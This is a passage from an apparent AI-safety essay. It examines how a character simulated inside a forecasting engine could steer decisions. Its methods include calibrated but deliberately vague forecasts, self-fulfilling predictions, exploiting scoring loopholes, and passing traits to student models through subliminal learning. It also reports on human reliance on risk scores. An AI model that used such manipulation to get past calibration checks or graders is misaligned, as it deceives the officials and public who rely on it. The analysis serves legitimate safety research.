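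The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its bias. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect can depend on the text around the question. One student that learned a preference for wolves under Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its responses with that prompt and 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

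Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that uses less compute by restricting how a network's weights can change. This conclusion now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues did find that, with about 25,800 number sequences, the student named cats 87% of the time under the most restrictive form of LoRA and 3% of the time under full training. But more data made transfer stronger, and other ways of restricting the change in weights had a similar effect to LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small model using full training without LoRA. Limiting how far a student can move from its starting point can therefore make the problem worse, even when it is meant as a precaution.

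Ordinary prose can carry traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases by a biased teacher, and two of the five traits transferred strongly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) passed on a preference for tigers in a similar way. But prose is harder to filter than numbers, so small differences in meaning may have carried some of the preference.

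Subliminal learning differs from steganography in Cachin's sense because the teacher needn't intend to send anything and the signal can't be perfectly hidden. If a biased teacher's data had exactly the same distribution as an unbiased teacher's, students would learn the same things from both. Tang and colleagues found part of the signal by replacing a teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so a check on number frequencies would detect much of the signal in some models and little in others. Such checks also require unbiased outputs for comparison, which an inference engine's users may not have.

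### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Most of these students learned from the words or numbers a teacher produced. An inference engine releases probabilities, which may reveal more about the network that produced them. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained teacher networks to memorise arbitrary labels for a set of inputs. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for only some of the inputs learned non-trivial information about the labels of the rest.

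In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a student model could learn part of a skill from a teacher model's probabilities but not from its words alone. They trained the teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill no model could have learned in pretraining. The student then trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to ordinary instructions, from which the experimenters had removed all digits and words related to the task. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words at each position, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. When it learned only from the words the teacher had written, its predictions explained none of the variation.

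More complex behaviour also transferred in part. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. These results are the most relevant to the worry about simulated agents because they involve conditional rules and a tendency to act, not just a preference such as liking owls.

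The teachers in these experiments revealed much more about the network per answer than a Predictor would. They gave probabilities for 32 words at every position, while a Predictor returns one number per question. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* gives some evidence of how much this matters. Its students saw only a random selection of the numbers that make up the teacher's internal state. With one number, the bias largely disappeared. It began to transfer with two or three, and came close to the teacher's level at about 50. A Predictor's answers may still be unsafe to train on, because a million answers to two decimals amount to 6.6 million bits. None of these experiments tested this directly by training a student on rounded probabilities for factual statements.

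Suppose an engineering firm trains its own assistant on a million of the engine's dam forecasts. If a character in the engine consistently overstates the risk, the assistant will learn to do the same, even without a hidden channel. Through subliminal learning, the assistant could also pick up the character's attitude to something else, such as which contractors deserve public work. This is most likely if the firm and the engine's builders started from the same pretrained model, as they might if both chose a popular model with public weights. A Scientist AI trained from random weights would share its starting weights with no other model unless LawZero released them.

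## What an agent can still choose when its probabilities must be calibrated

A ministry that can't see inside the engine can still check its record. An engine is *calibrated* if, of all the events to which it gives a probability of 10%, about 10% happen, and likewise for every other value. A character that reported 10% for every dam with a true risk of 9% would eventually fail this check, although the ministry would need thousands of forecasts to notice the gap. But a character that passes the check can still choose how much of what it knows to put into each answer, and when forecasts affect events, it can sometimes choose which forecast comes true.

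### Calibrated answers that withhold information

Suppose the ministry asks about 100 dams, and the agent knows which four will fail within the year if their reservoirs stay full. A fully informative engine would report 100% for those four and 0% for the rest, and the ministry would drain four reservoirs. An agent that wants more reservoirs drained can group those four dams with 36 sound ones, report 10% for all 40, and report 0% for the other 60. These probabilities are calibrated, because four of the 40 dams (10%) would fail and none of the other 60 would, but the ministry would drain 40 reservoirs.

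An agent that wants the reservoirs left full can report 4% for all 100 dams. These forecasts are also calibrated, but the ministry drains nothing and four dams fail. By grouping the dams differently, the agent can make the ministry drain any number of reservoirs from 0 to 40. It can't reach 41, because 41 calibrated forecasts of at least 10% would require at least 4.1 failures, and only four dams fail.

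Economists call this kind of selective vagueness Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge who both start with a 30% probability that a defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the result truthfully. If his investigation leaves no doubt, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. He gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

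Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the judge updates rationally, the only restriction on the prosecutor is that her possible beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. The dam forecasts meet this restriction, since 40% of them are 10% and 60% are 0%, which averages 4%. In both examples, the persuader's best strategy leaves the decision-maker exactly at her threshold when she does what he wants, and certain when she doesn't. A cluster of forecasts at exactly 10% might therefore make the ministry suspicious. But the agent could avoid the cluster, with a modest loss of influence, by reporting about 12% for 33 dams instead of 10% for 40.

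The agent's advantage comes from the sharp threshold. Suppose the ministry instead released 1% of a reservoir's water for each percentage point of risk. If the reservoirs were all the same size, the ministry would release as much water after forty forecasts of 10% as after four of 100%. The agent could still influence which reservoirs the water came from, but not how much the ministry released in total.

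A simulated character can keep its method hidden in a way that the prosecutor can't, because the ministry doesn't know how the character groups the dams. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal its result. The ministry can use a calibration check to confirm that "10%" means 10%, but not to find out that the engine could have given more information.

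### When the score cannot see the outcome

A *proper scoring rule* is a way to grade forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. One example is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1, anything else counts as 0, and a lower score is better. If all 100 reservoirs stayed full, the agent that grouped 40 dams together would have a mean squared error of

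(4 × 0.9² + 36 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.036,

while the fully informative engine's error would be 0. So a proper scoring rule penalises vagueness that a calibration check misses. The ministry might still not recognise 0.036 as a bad score, since reporting 4% for every dam would give 0.0384.

The larger problem is that once a reservoir is drained, nobody can learn whether its dam would have failed. Suppose the ministry drains the 40 reservoirs and scores only the forecasts for the other 60 dams. The agent gave each of those dams a 0% chance of failing, and all 60 are still standing, so it gets a perfect score. The fully informative engine would also get a perfect score, on the 96 dams whose reservoirs stayed full.

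It would be even worse to record the drained dams as dams that didn't fail. The informative engine forecast certain failure for four dams that are still standing, so its mean squared error would be 0.04, compared with only 0.004 for the vague agent. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) explains that risk models in intensive care or policing are meant to trigger actions that make their own predictions wrong, and that retraining on the results can build this effect into the next model as *performative bias*. A dam engine retrained on these records would learn that the four dams had been safe, although they would have failed if they hadn't been drained.

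The ministry could inspect the dams after draining the reservoirs, if an inspection could show whether they would have failed. It could also leave some reservoirs full at random, but then it would have to accept an occasional disaster to get an unbiased score. Training the engine only on past dams with known outcomes would avoid both the inspections and the disasters. That would teach the engine to be precise about those dams, but a character could still be vague about the future.

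### Forecasts that change what they are about

So far the agent has exploited knowledge that the ministry lacks. It has another kind of freedom if its forecast changes the chance of the event. Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, a term Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions change its environment, which then produces the data for retraining the model.

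The problem is much older than the term. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts a reply in which three other scholars showed that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes. Let f(*q*) be the chance of an event after someone announces a probability of *q*. The announcement is *self-confirming* if f(*q*) = *q*. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the difference f(*q*) − *q* is at least 0 when *q* = 0 and at most 0 when *q* = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must therefore equal 0 for some *q*, so at least one announcement is self-confirming.

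The ministry's rule is discontinuous, since the ministry drains a dam's reservoir if the engine announces a 10% or higher chance of failure and leaves it full otherwise. Suppose the dam has a 15% chance of failing if the reservoir stays full and no chance if the ministry drains it. Announcing less than 10% makes the true chance 15%, and announcing 10% or more makes it zero, so no announcement is self-confirming. The ministry can avoid the problem by asking for the chance of failure if the reservoir stays full, which is 15% whatever the ministry does next. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops this approach and notes that most earlier work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events.

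Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. This is consistent with the dam example because he counts predictions as accurate if a set of statistical tests can't distinguish them from reality. Suppose many dams had a 15% risk, and the engine announced 9% for five eighths of them and 10% for the rest. The average forecast and the share of dams that failed would both be about 9.4%. A test that compared only averages would detect no error, though every forecast would be wrong for its own dam. Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. Here, the ministry would leave most of the reservoirs full despite a risk above its threshold.

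### The random walk, where almost any forecast comes true

Some events have many self-confirming forecasts, and then an agent can choose among them without ever being wrong. In Bengio and colleagues' random-walk example, the chance of an upward step equals the forecast that the engine releases, except that a forecast below 25% has the same effect as 25%, and one above 75% the same effect as 75%. Every forecast from 25% to 75% therefore makes itself true. (The inequality printed in the paper would make the chance of an upward step one minus the forecast. It must be reversed, since the paper treats every forecast in this range as self-confirming, and with the printed version only 50% would be.)

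Suppose the engine forecasts 75% at each of 100 steps. On average, the number goes up 75 times and down 25 times, so it ends about 50 above where it started. If the engine always forecasts 25%, the number ends about 50 below. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected squared error. An agent that chose between them could make it almost certain or almost impossible that the number would end more than 20 above its starting point. Influence is hard to define here because an honest agent could give either set of forecasts.

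The wider range also lets the agent steer towards a target much faster than forecasts of 49% and 51% did. If the agent forecasts 75% when the number is below 20, 25% when it is above 20 and 50% when it is at 20, a number that starts at zero reaches 20 in about 40 steps and then stays an average of one step away.

Self-confirming forecasts also weaken the limit that posterior weight places on the agent. Suppose an explanation with 2% of the weight contains an agent and predicts an upward step with a probability of 75%, whatever the engine releases. The other explanations correctly predict that the chance will equal the released forecast *q*. The engine's own prediction, given that it releases *q*, is then

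0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × *q*,

which equals *q* only when *q* is 75%. If the engine must release an exactly self-confirming forecast, an agent with 2% of the weight decides what that forecast is. The agent's explanation doesn't lose any weight afterwards, because upward steps then do happen 75% of the time.

This happens because any forecast in the range would be self-confirming under the other explanations. The agent has less influence when only one forecast would be. For example, if raising the forecast by one point raised the outcome by 0.9 points, the same agent could move the self-confirming forecast about 17% of the way towards its own number, which is still more than eight times its share of the weight.

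### What consequence-invariance forbids in the random walk

A consequence-invariant Predictor could not steer the number towards 20 because the random walk has a mirror symmetry, in which up swaps with down and each position swaps with its negative. The Predictor must therefore give an upward step from +10 the same probability as a downward step from −10. To steer towards 20, it would have to forecast 75% for an upward step from both positions, but forecasting 75% at +10 requires it to forecast 25% for an upward step at −10.

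Bengio and colleagues admit that this protection doesn't cover the target of zero, which the symmetry leaves unchanged. They also admit that its strength is limited by how many such symmetries the engine's query language can express, which they don't analyse. The mirror rule would also allow a Predictor to push the number further from zero on whichever side it was already on, by forecasting 75% at every position above zero and 25% at every position below.

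The result also depends on the prior over the engine's own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues assume that all possible forecasts are equally likely. They note that if the prior instead put all its probability on one particular set of self-confirming forecasts, a Predictor that released exactly those would pass the test. A second version of the example puts the number on a ring and shifts its starting point at random after deployment. A consequence-invariant Predictor then can't favour any position on the ring, whatever the prior on its forecasts.

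Real events rarely have such symmetries. If a dam has a 9% chance of failing, swapping "fails" with "stands" doesn't preserve the prior, so the mirror argument doesn't rule out a forecast that favours one outcome. Swapping two dams with identical evidence would preserve the prior, so the Predictor couldn't overstate the risk of only one, but it could still overstate the risk of both. Because the condition applies only to training, a Predictor with lopsided errors could break even the mirror rule.

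### When a better score comes from changing the event

An engine doesn't need a character with aims to exploit this freedom, if its developers train it on how accurate its released forecasts turn out to be. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run after a forecast of *p* is

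f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9).

The self-confirming forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, although one describes a fairly safe bank and the other a probable collapse. Announcing 100% would raise the chance of a run to 94.6% and lower the expected error to 0.054. An AI that cared only about this score would therefore announce that a run was certain, and would very probably cause one.

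Events are easier to predict when their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that proper scoring rules give higher expected scores for more extreme distributions, so a forecaster that can influence events has an incentive to push their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

This happens beyond the bank example too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-confirming and some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. For example, suppose the self-confirming forecast is 30%, and raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 23%, although making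 that forecast gives the event a chance of about 29%.

A scoring rule can make this gap arbitrarily small if there are only two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them. But the rule has to penalize similar errors very differently. If forecasts can move outcomes one for one and the permitted gap is 0.01, the rule in the proof penalizes errors near 67% about 130,000 times as heavily as errors near 50%. An AI trained with it might learn very little about events with probabilities near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

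Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods that avoid this incentive. A developer can hold the forecast's effects fixed while fitting the forecast, deploy the result, and repeat. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, the next version forecasts 47.6%, and the sequence falls towards 10%. A first forecast of 70% eventually leads to 90% instead. The AI ends up honest without preferring either outcome, but the first forecast affects which one it reaches. A character that nudged that forecast from 59% to 61% would eventually raise the chance of a run from about 10% to about 90%.

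### Whether next-word training rewards prophecy

A pretrained language model is never trained this way, because the text it learns to predict is fixed. If the model writes that a bank will collapse, training does not reward it when the bank collapses a year later. A faulty model might still produce harmful text because such text is likely to come next, but training would not have given it an incentive to write self-fulfilling prophecies.

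This is a good reply to the worry that pretraining rewards self-fulfilling forecasts, but Hudson lists other ways the behaviour could arise. A model might learn to compare possible predictions by their expected scores. Competition between companies might favour models whose forecasts come true. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly once its forecasts can influence outcomes. Even a model that hasn't learned to favour self-fulfilling forecasts needs some way to forecast a share price that depends on its forecast. It might look for a self-confirming answer, or predict how the market would respond to a cruder version of itself.

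A simulated agent can make self-fulfilling forecasts without being rewarded for them. If the model answers as a fund manager who owns the shares he is forecasting, he will choose the highest forecast that the market's reaction would make true. His motive comes from his role in the text, and his record of accurate forecasts makes it easier for him to do this again.

### Answers that nobody reads

One remedy is Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle*, which is rewarded for an answer only in occasional rounds when nobody reads it. The reward is *I* × S(F, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the system erases the answer before anyone sees it and 0 otherwise, S is a proper scoring rule, F is the quantity being predicted and *o* is the answer. The oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have when nobody reads its answer.

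This would also remove the loophole of the drained reservoir. If the ministry leaves reservoirs full when it has no forecast, the outcome is visible whenever the system erases an answer, so the vague agent is penalized for its error of 0.036. But if four dams a year would fail if left full, and the system erases one answer in 100, then about once every 25 years a dam will fail while a correct warning sits in a sealed file.

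Another drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, but the company earned 7.8 when people read it. The self-confirming forecast was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for the ones people read.

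The method also needs questions that an automatic system can grade. After an answer is erased, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

Erasure could make a simulated character easier to train away, because the character can't lie only in the answers people will read unless it can predict which answers the system will erase. But if the character lies about only one dam and the system erases one answer in 100, the lie has a 99% chance of going ungraded.

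### Training predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy starts from conditional forecasts, in which the engine forecasts what would happen under each available action and the decision-maker then chooses one. This stops a forecast from affecting the event once the action is fixed, but it gives the engine an incentive to influence the choice of action. Hudson uses an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The engine's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both chances accurately, the decision-maker takes the better action and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and the expected score improves to −0.56 because that action's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast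 is never tested, because the better action is not taken.

To remove this incentive, Hudson has two or more predictors compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An action that makes the outcome easier to predict helps all the predictors equally, so none of them gains from influencing the choice. Hudson proves that under a suitable decision rule, the decision-maker takes the best action, and every predictor is honest about that action. He also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

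Suppose one predictor claims that a dam is certain to fail if its reservoir stays full, and its rival honestly reports 9%. If the ministry believes the rival and leaves the reservoir full, the rival can expect a much better score. But this requires the ministry to be willing to believe the more favourable forecast, which is the opposite of the cautious rule of taking the highest estimate of harm from any credible theory. With only two predictors, the ministry can average their forecasts instead, if its preferences satisfy a standard axiom of decision theory.

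Hudson tested the method on a small network with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. With ordinary training, the network became good at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting the outcomes of the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive training, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned, faster than removing the incentive did. The experiment built the incentive to manipulate directly into the training, so it isolates the effect of that incentive but doesn't test a character inside a language model.

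The theory assumes that the predictors have the same information, and the method gives them only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. In an online discussion, Hudson said it wasn't yet known how small the differences between predictors had to be for the method to work. If both predictors come from the same pretrained model, a character that wants reservoirs drained may appear in both and overstate the risk equally. Either predictor would score better by giving a more accurate estimate, but the character may care more about the reservoir than the score. Training would then have to remove the character, because competition alone would not expose it.

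### Letting the Scaffold choose

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among self-confirming forecasts to the Scaffold. The Predictor only answers questions like "What is the chance of a bank run if the system releases a forecast of 10%?", and the data and the prior determine a single honest answer to each. The Scaffold can query the Predictor about every candidate forecast and keep those for which the answer equals the forecast. If several remain, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, which in the bank example means releasing 10%.

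If no forecast is self-confirming, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to release the one that comes closest. In the dam example, a forecast of 9% misses by 6 points, because the ministry leaves the reservoir full and the risk stays at 15%. A forecast of 10% misses by 10 points, because the ministry drains the reservoir and the risk falls to zero. A Scaffold that simply minimised this gap would release 9%. The Guardrail would not stop this if the ministry would also have left the reservoir full without a forecast. A Scaffold that gave priority to reducing predicted harm would release 10% instead.

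Minimising the gap would also let an agent with a small posterior weight control the random walk. With 2% of the weight, it can make 75% the only exactly self-confirming forecast, even though every other forecast from 25% to 75% misses by at most one percentage point. A Scaffold that ignored gaps of up to one point could use some other criterion to choose any forecast in that range. This tolerance makes sense anyway, since a trained network's own errors may well be larger.

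A character that distorts the Predictor's estimates can still mislead the Scaffold, even when the Scaffold's code works as intended. If the estimates are undistorted, someone still has to write the criterion. Most people would agree that a bank run is worse than no bank run, but they would disagree about which of two self-confirming election forecasts does less harm. Whoever wrote the criterion would then be steering the election, though at least other people could read the criterion and object.

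## How far decision-makers follow a probability

The ministry in the dam example always drains the reservoir when the engine reports at least 10%. Few real decision-makers are that obedient. They have other information and aims of their own, and they often overrule the number. If an answer affects an event E only because someone may act on it, a character's influence on E is the product of two differences:

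influence on E = [P(act | shaped answer) − P(act | honest answer)] × [P(E | act) − P(E | do not act)].

Under the ministry's rule, the first difference is 1 whenever the two answers fall on opposite sides of 10%. It is 0 for an official who ignores the engine. Experiments with risk scores and forecasts give some idea of where real people fall between 0 and 1.

### Risk scores in courts

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone the police have just arrested. The Public Safety Assessment is a points formula that uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. The judge gets the ratings, the inputs and the recommendation, but no argument for them.

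Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran what they believe was the first field trial of how such a score affects judges. Court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. In 1,891 first hearings, the share of people released without cash bail was almost the same whether the judge had the score (74.4%) or not (74.8%).

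But seeing the score did change the judge's decisions in individual cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions in this trial with the formula's recommendations. The judge went against the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. That drop of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0 points, so it is probably not due to chance. Where the formula recommended cash bail, showing the score raised the share of people given cash bail from 43% to 52%. Where it recommended release, showing the score lowered that share from 15% to 11%. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall share barely changed.

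If a character falsely changed the recommendation from release to cash bail, the chance of cash bail might rise by about 12 percentage points. This figure is only a rough indication because it adds together effects on different groups of defendants, but it is far from both 0 and 100 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's rate of mistakes with and without the score. Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done without it, but the trial assigned the score more or less at random, so the two rates could still be compared. Following the formula alone tended to produce worse decisions than the judge's, partly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. So the judge was probably right to overrule it fairly often. The data are interim results from one county.

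A newer trial in four Utah counties is closer to the inference engine in one respect, because the judges decided from paper files, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests, in which judges saw the same score for a random selection of defendants. The judges were much harsher than the formula. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it. When the formula recommended release, the judges agreed about 20% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 28% of the time after seeing it. When it recommended against release, seeing the recommendation made almost no difference.

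In both places, seeing the score moved agreement with it by about six points, but the Utah judges still disagreed with it in more than half of all cases. Having less other information did not make them defer to it. They had the police officer's sworn account and could look up criminal records, which was evidently enough for them to form their own view.

### A cutoff on a sentencing form

Virginia gives better evidence about thresholds. From July 2002, its courts used a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, larceny or fraud offences whose sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission set a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter. If a defendant scored below it, someone ticked the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. The judge could find the exact score further back in the paperwork, but it only ranked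 defendants by risk and didn't give a probability of reoffending.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, so a sudden difference in their sentences probably comes from the box on the risk assessment form. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The state had a similar form for sex offenders, on which a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence. Those just above a cutoff on that form received sentences 34% longer than those just below it.

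Judges still used a lot of discretion. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders with a ticked box avoided the usual sentence. Judges were particularly unwilling to jail young defendants, whom the formula rated as high-risk. If judges had fully followed the formula, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4.

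Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after 2002 to see whether the policy changed outcomes overall. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because longer sentences for some people offset shorter ones for others. They found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also finds no detectable gain in public safety. But a character with a preference about who goes to prison might not care about the totals. In Virginia, moving someone across the score's cutoff changed that person's chance of prison by 6 percentage points, so about 17 errors that did this would change one decision on average.

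### Forecasts that the public reads

An election forecast reaches millions of people at once. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people respond to a candidate's probability of winning. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race, expressed as a share of the vote, a chance of winning, or both. The two formats described the same polls, so 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

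People who saw only the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote. Those who saw only an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide, and were more certain who would win. Yet they estimated the chance of a win at 69.9% on average, well below the 87% they had just read. About one in eleven seemed to mistake the chance of winning for the vote share.

Westwood and colleagues then had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. Each player started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team, gaining $2 if it won and losing $2 if it lost. Before deciding, the players saw a vote share and a probability of victory, which supposedly came from a poll but which the researchers had drawn at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable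 effect.

The game shows that an uninformative number will make people think less about their own influence. Whether real voters do the same is much less clear. Gelman (2020), in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, collects the main objections. Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that the survey found people underconfident, which contradicted the paper's thesis. He has a point, since people who read 87% answered 69.9%. A defender replied that someone can discount a probability and still picture a landslide, and that turnout depends on whether the race feels close.

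Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities make people's beliefs more extreme. But he found no significant effect on intentions to vote across four studies with 854 people (p = 0.13). He also noted that the distortion is smallest in close races, where turnout matters most. One of the paper's authors replied that 93% of people in their survey said they would vote, so an effect could appear only if voting had a cost. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, thought the null result was too noisy to be conclusive, but he also doubted that such a small intervention could have large effects. He said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

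If the game's results did carry over, voting would change gradually with the probability. An agent with 2% of the posterior weight could move the probability at most about two points further from even odds, which would lower voting by roughly a third of a percentage point. Each person's chance of voting would barely change, but a public forecast can still have a large total effect, in this case 3,400 fewer votes among a million people.

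People also seem to have followed a false number in one real episode. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a mistaken 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, based on partial counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50% and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence. But this was a single event with no comparison group, and some traders may have misread the same early counts themselves.

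### Advice from a language model

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested forecasts from a language model, including deliberately poor ones. In November 2023 they asked online participants (991 after exclusions) six questions about the following month, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. One group could talk to GPT-4-Turbo, which was told to forecast like an expert. A second group could talk to the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

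When the researchers asked both assistants the questions directly, the poor assistant's answers were too high by 13% to 471%, while the good assistant's were off by 4% to 55%. Yet both groups with GPT-4-Turbo beat the control group, by 24% and 28%, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The quality of the advice may still have mattered. One question was about the total computing speed of the Bitcoin network, which many people apparently confused with the price of a bitcoin. Their answers were far too low, so an assistant that encouraged higher numbers helped by accident. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they say it needs replication. On the migration question, the poor assistant's answer was nearly six times the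 true figure. Its users had twice the average error of those with the good assistant and did about as well as the control group.

People seem to have used the conversation to improve their reasoning rather than simply copying the number. An inference engine that returns only a probability offers no conversation, so its users would have less help noticing a bad answer. The study had no group that worked without AI, and it scored the accuracy of people's forecasts, which doesn't show how closely they followed the assistant. Participants estimated quantities, and none had to make a decision that affected anyone else.

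The model is also very old by current standards. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting to chess, where humans could still improve a computer's play for about a decade, and then no longer could. If forecasting goes the same way, a user who overrules the engine will usually make the answer worse. Deferring would then be sensible on average, but nobody would catch the cases where the engine is wrong.

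### What makes people rely on a number

Virginia's judges responded to a ticked box near a cutoff. The box reported a risk, but it also let judges give a lighter sentence without the written justification they must provide for any sentence outside the guidelines. A threshold probably influences officials more when crossing it changes what they may do without explanation. Many institutions have thresholds like this, including banks with lending rules and hospitals with treatment protocols.

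Blame also affects how far decision-makers follow a probability. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than detaining someone who would not have. Officially, the sex-offender score could only justify harsher sentences, yet average sentences fell after the state introduced it, perhaps because judges could cite a low score to defend a lenient sentence. Similarly, a minister who drains a reservoir after a reported 10% risk of dam failure can cite the engine if people complain about the water shortage. If he leaves the reservoir full and the dam fails, the same report is evidence against him. A character may therefore influence officials more easily by overstating danger than by understating it.

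A good record should make people rely on a forecaster more, although none of these studies tested this by varying the record. The Virginia results fit this idea. Judges there gradually paid less attention to the official formula, and even the best formula that Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. FiveThirtyEight, by contrast, had called nearly every state correctly in 2008, and traders apparently still watched it ten years later. If an engine predicted dam failures far better than engineers could, decision-makers would have much more reason to follow it than judges had to follow a nine-item checklist. The court trials may therefore underestimate how far people would follow such an engine.

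Having no second source matters mainly when people can't judge the question themselves. A judge can read an arrest report and form an opinion, but a minister probably can't inspect a dam. If the ministry has dismissed its engineers because the engine outperforms them, nobody will be able to tell him that 10% looks high. If software opens the sluice gates automatically at 10%, he can't even hesitate, and the first difference in the formula is 1 for every false report that crosses that threshold, regardless of how judges in Wisconsin behave.

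### A rule that acts at 10%

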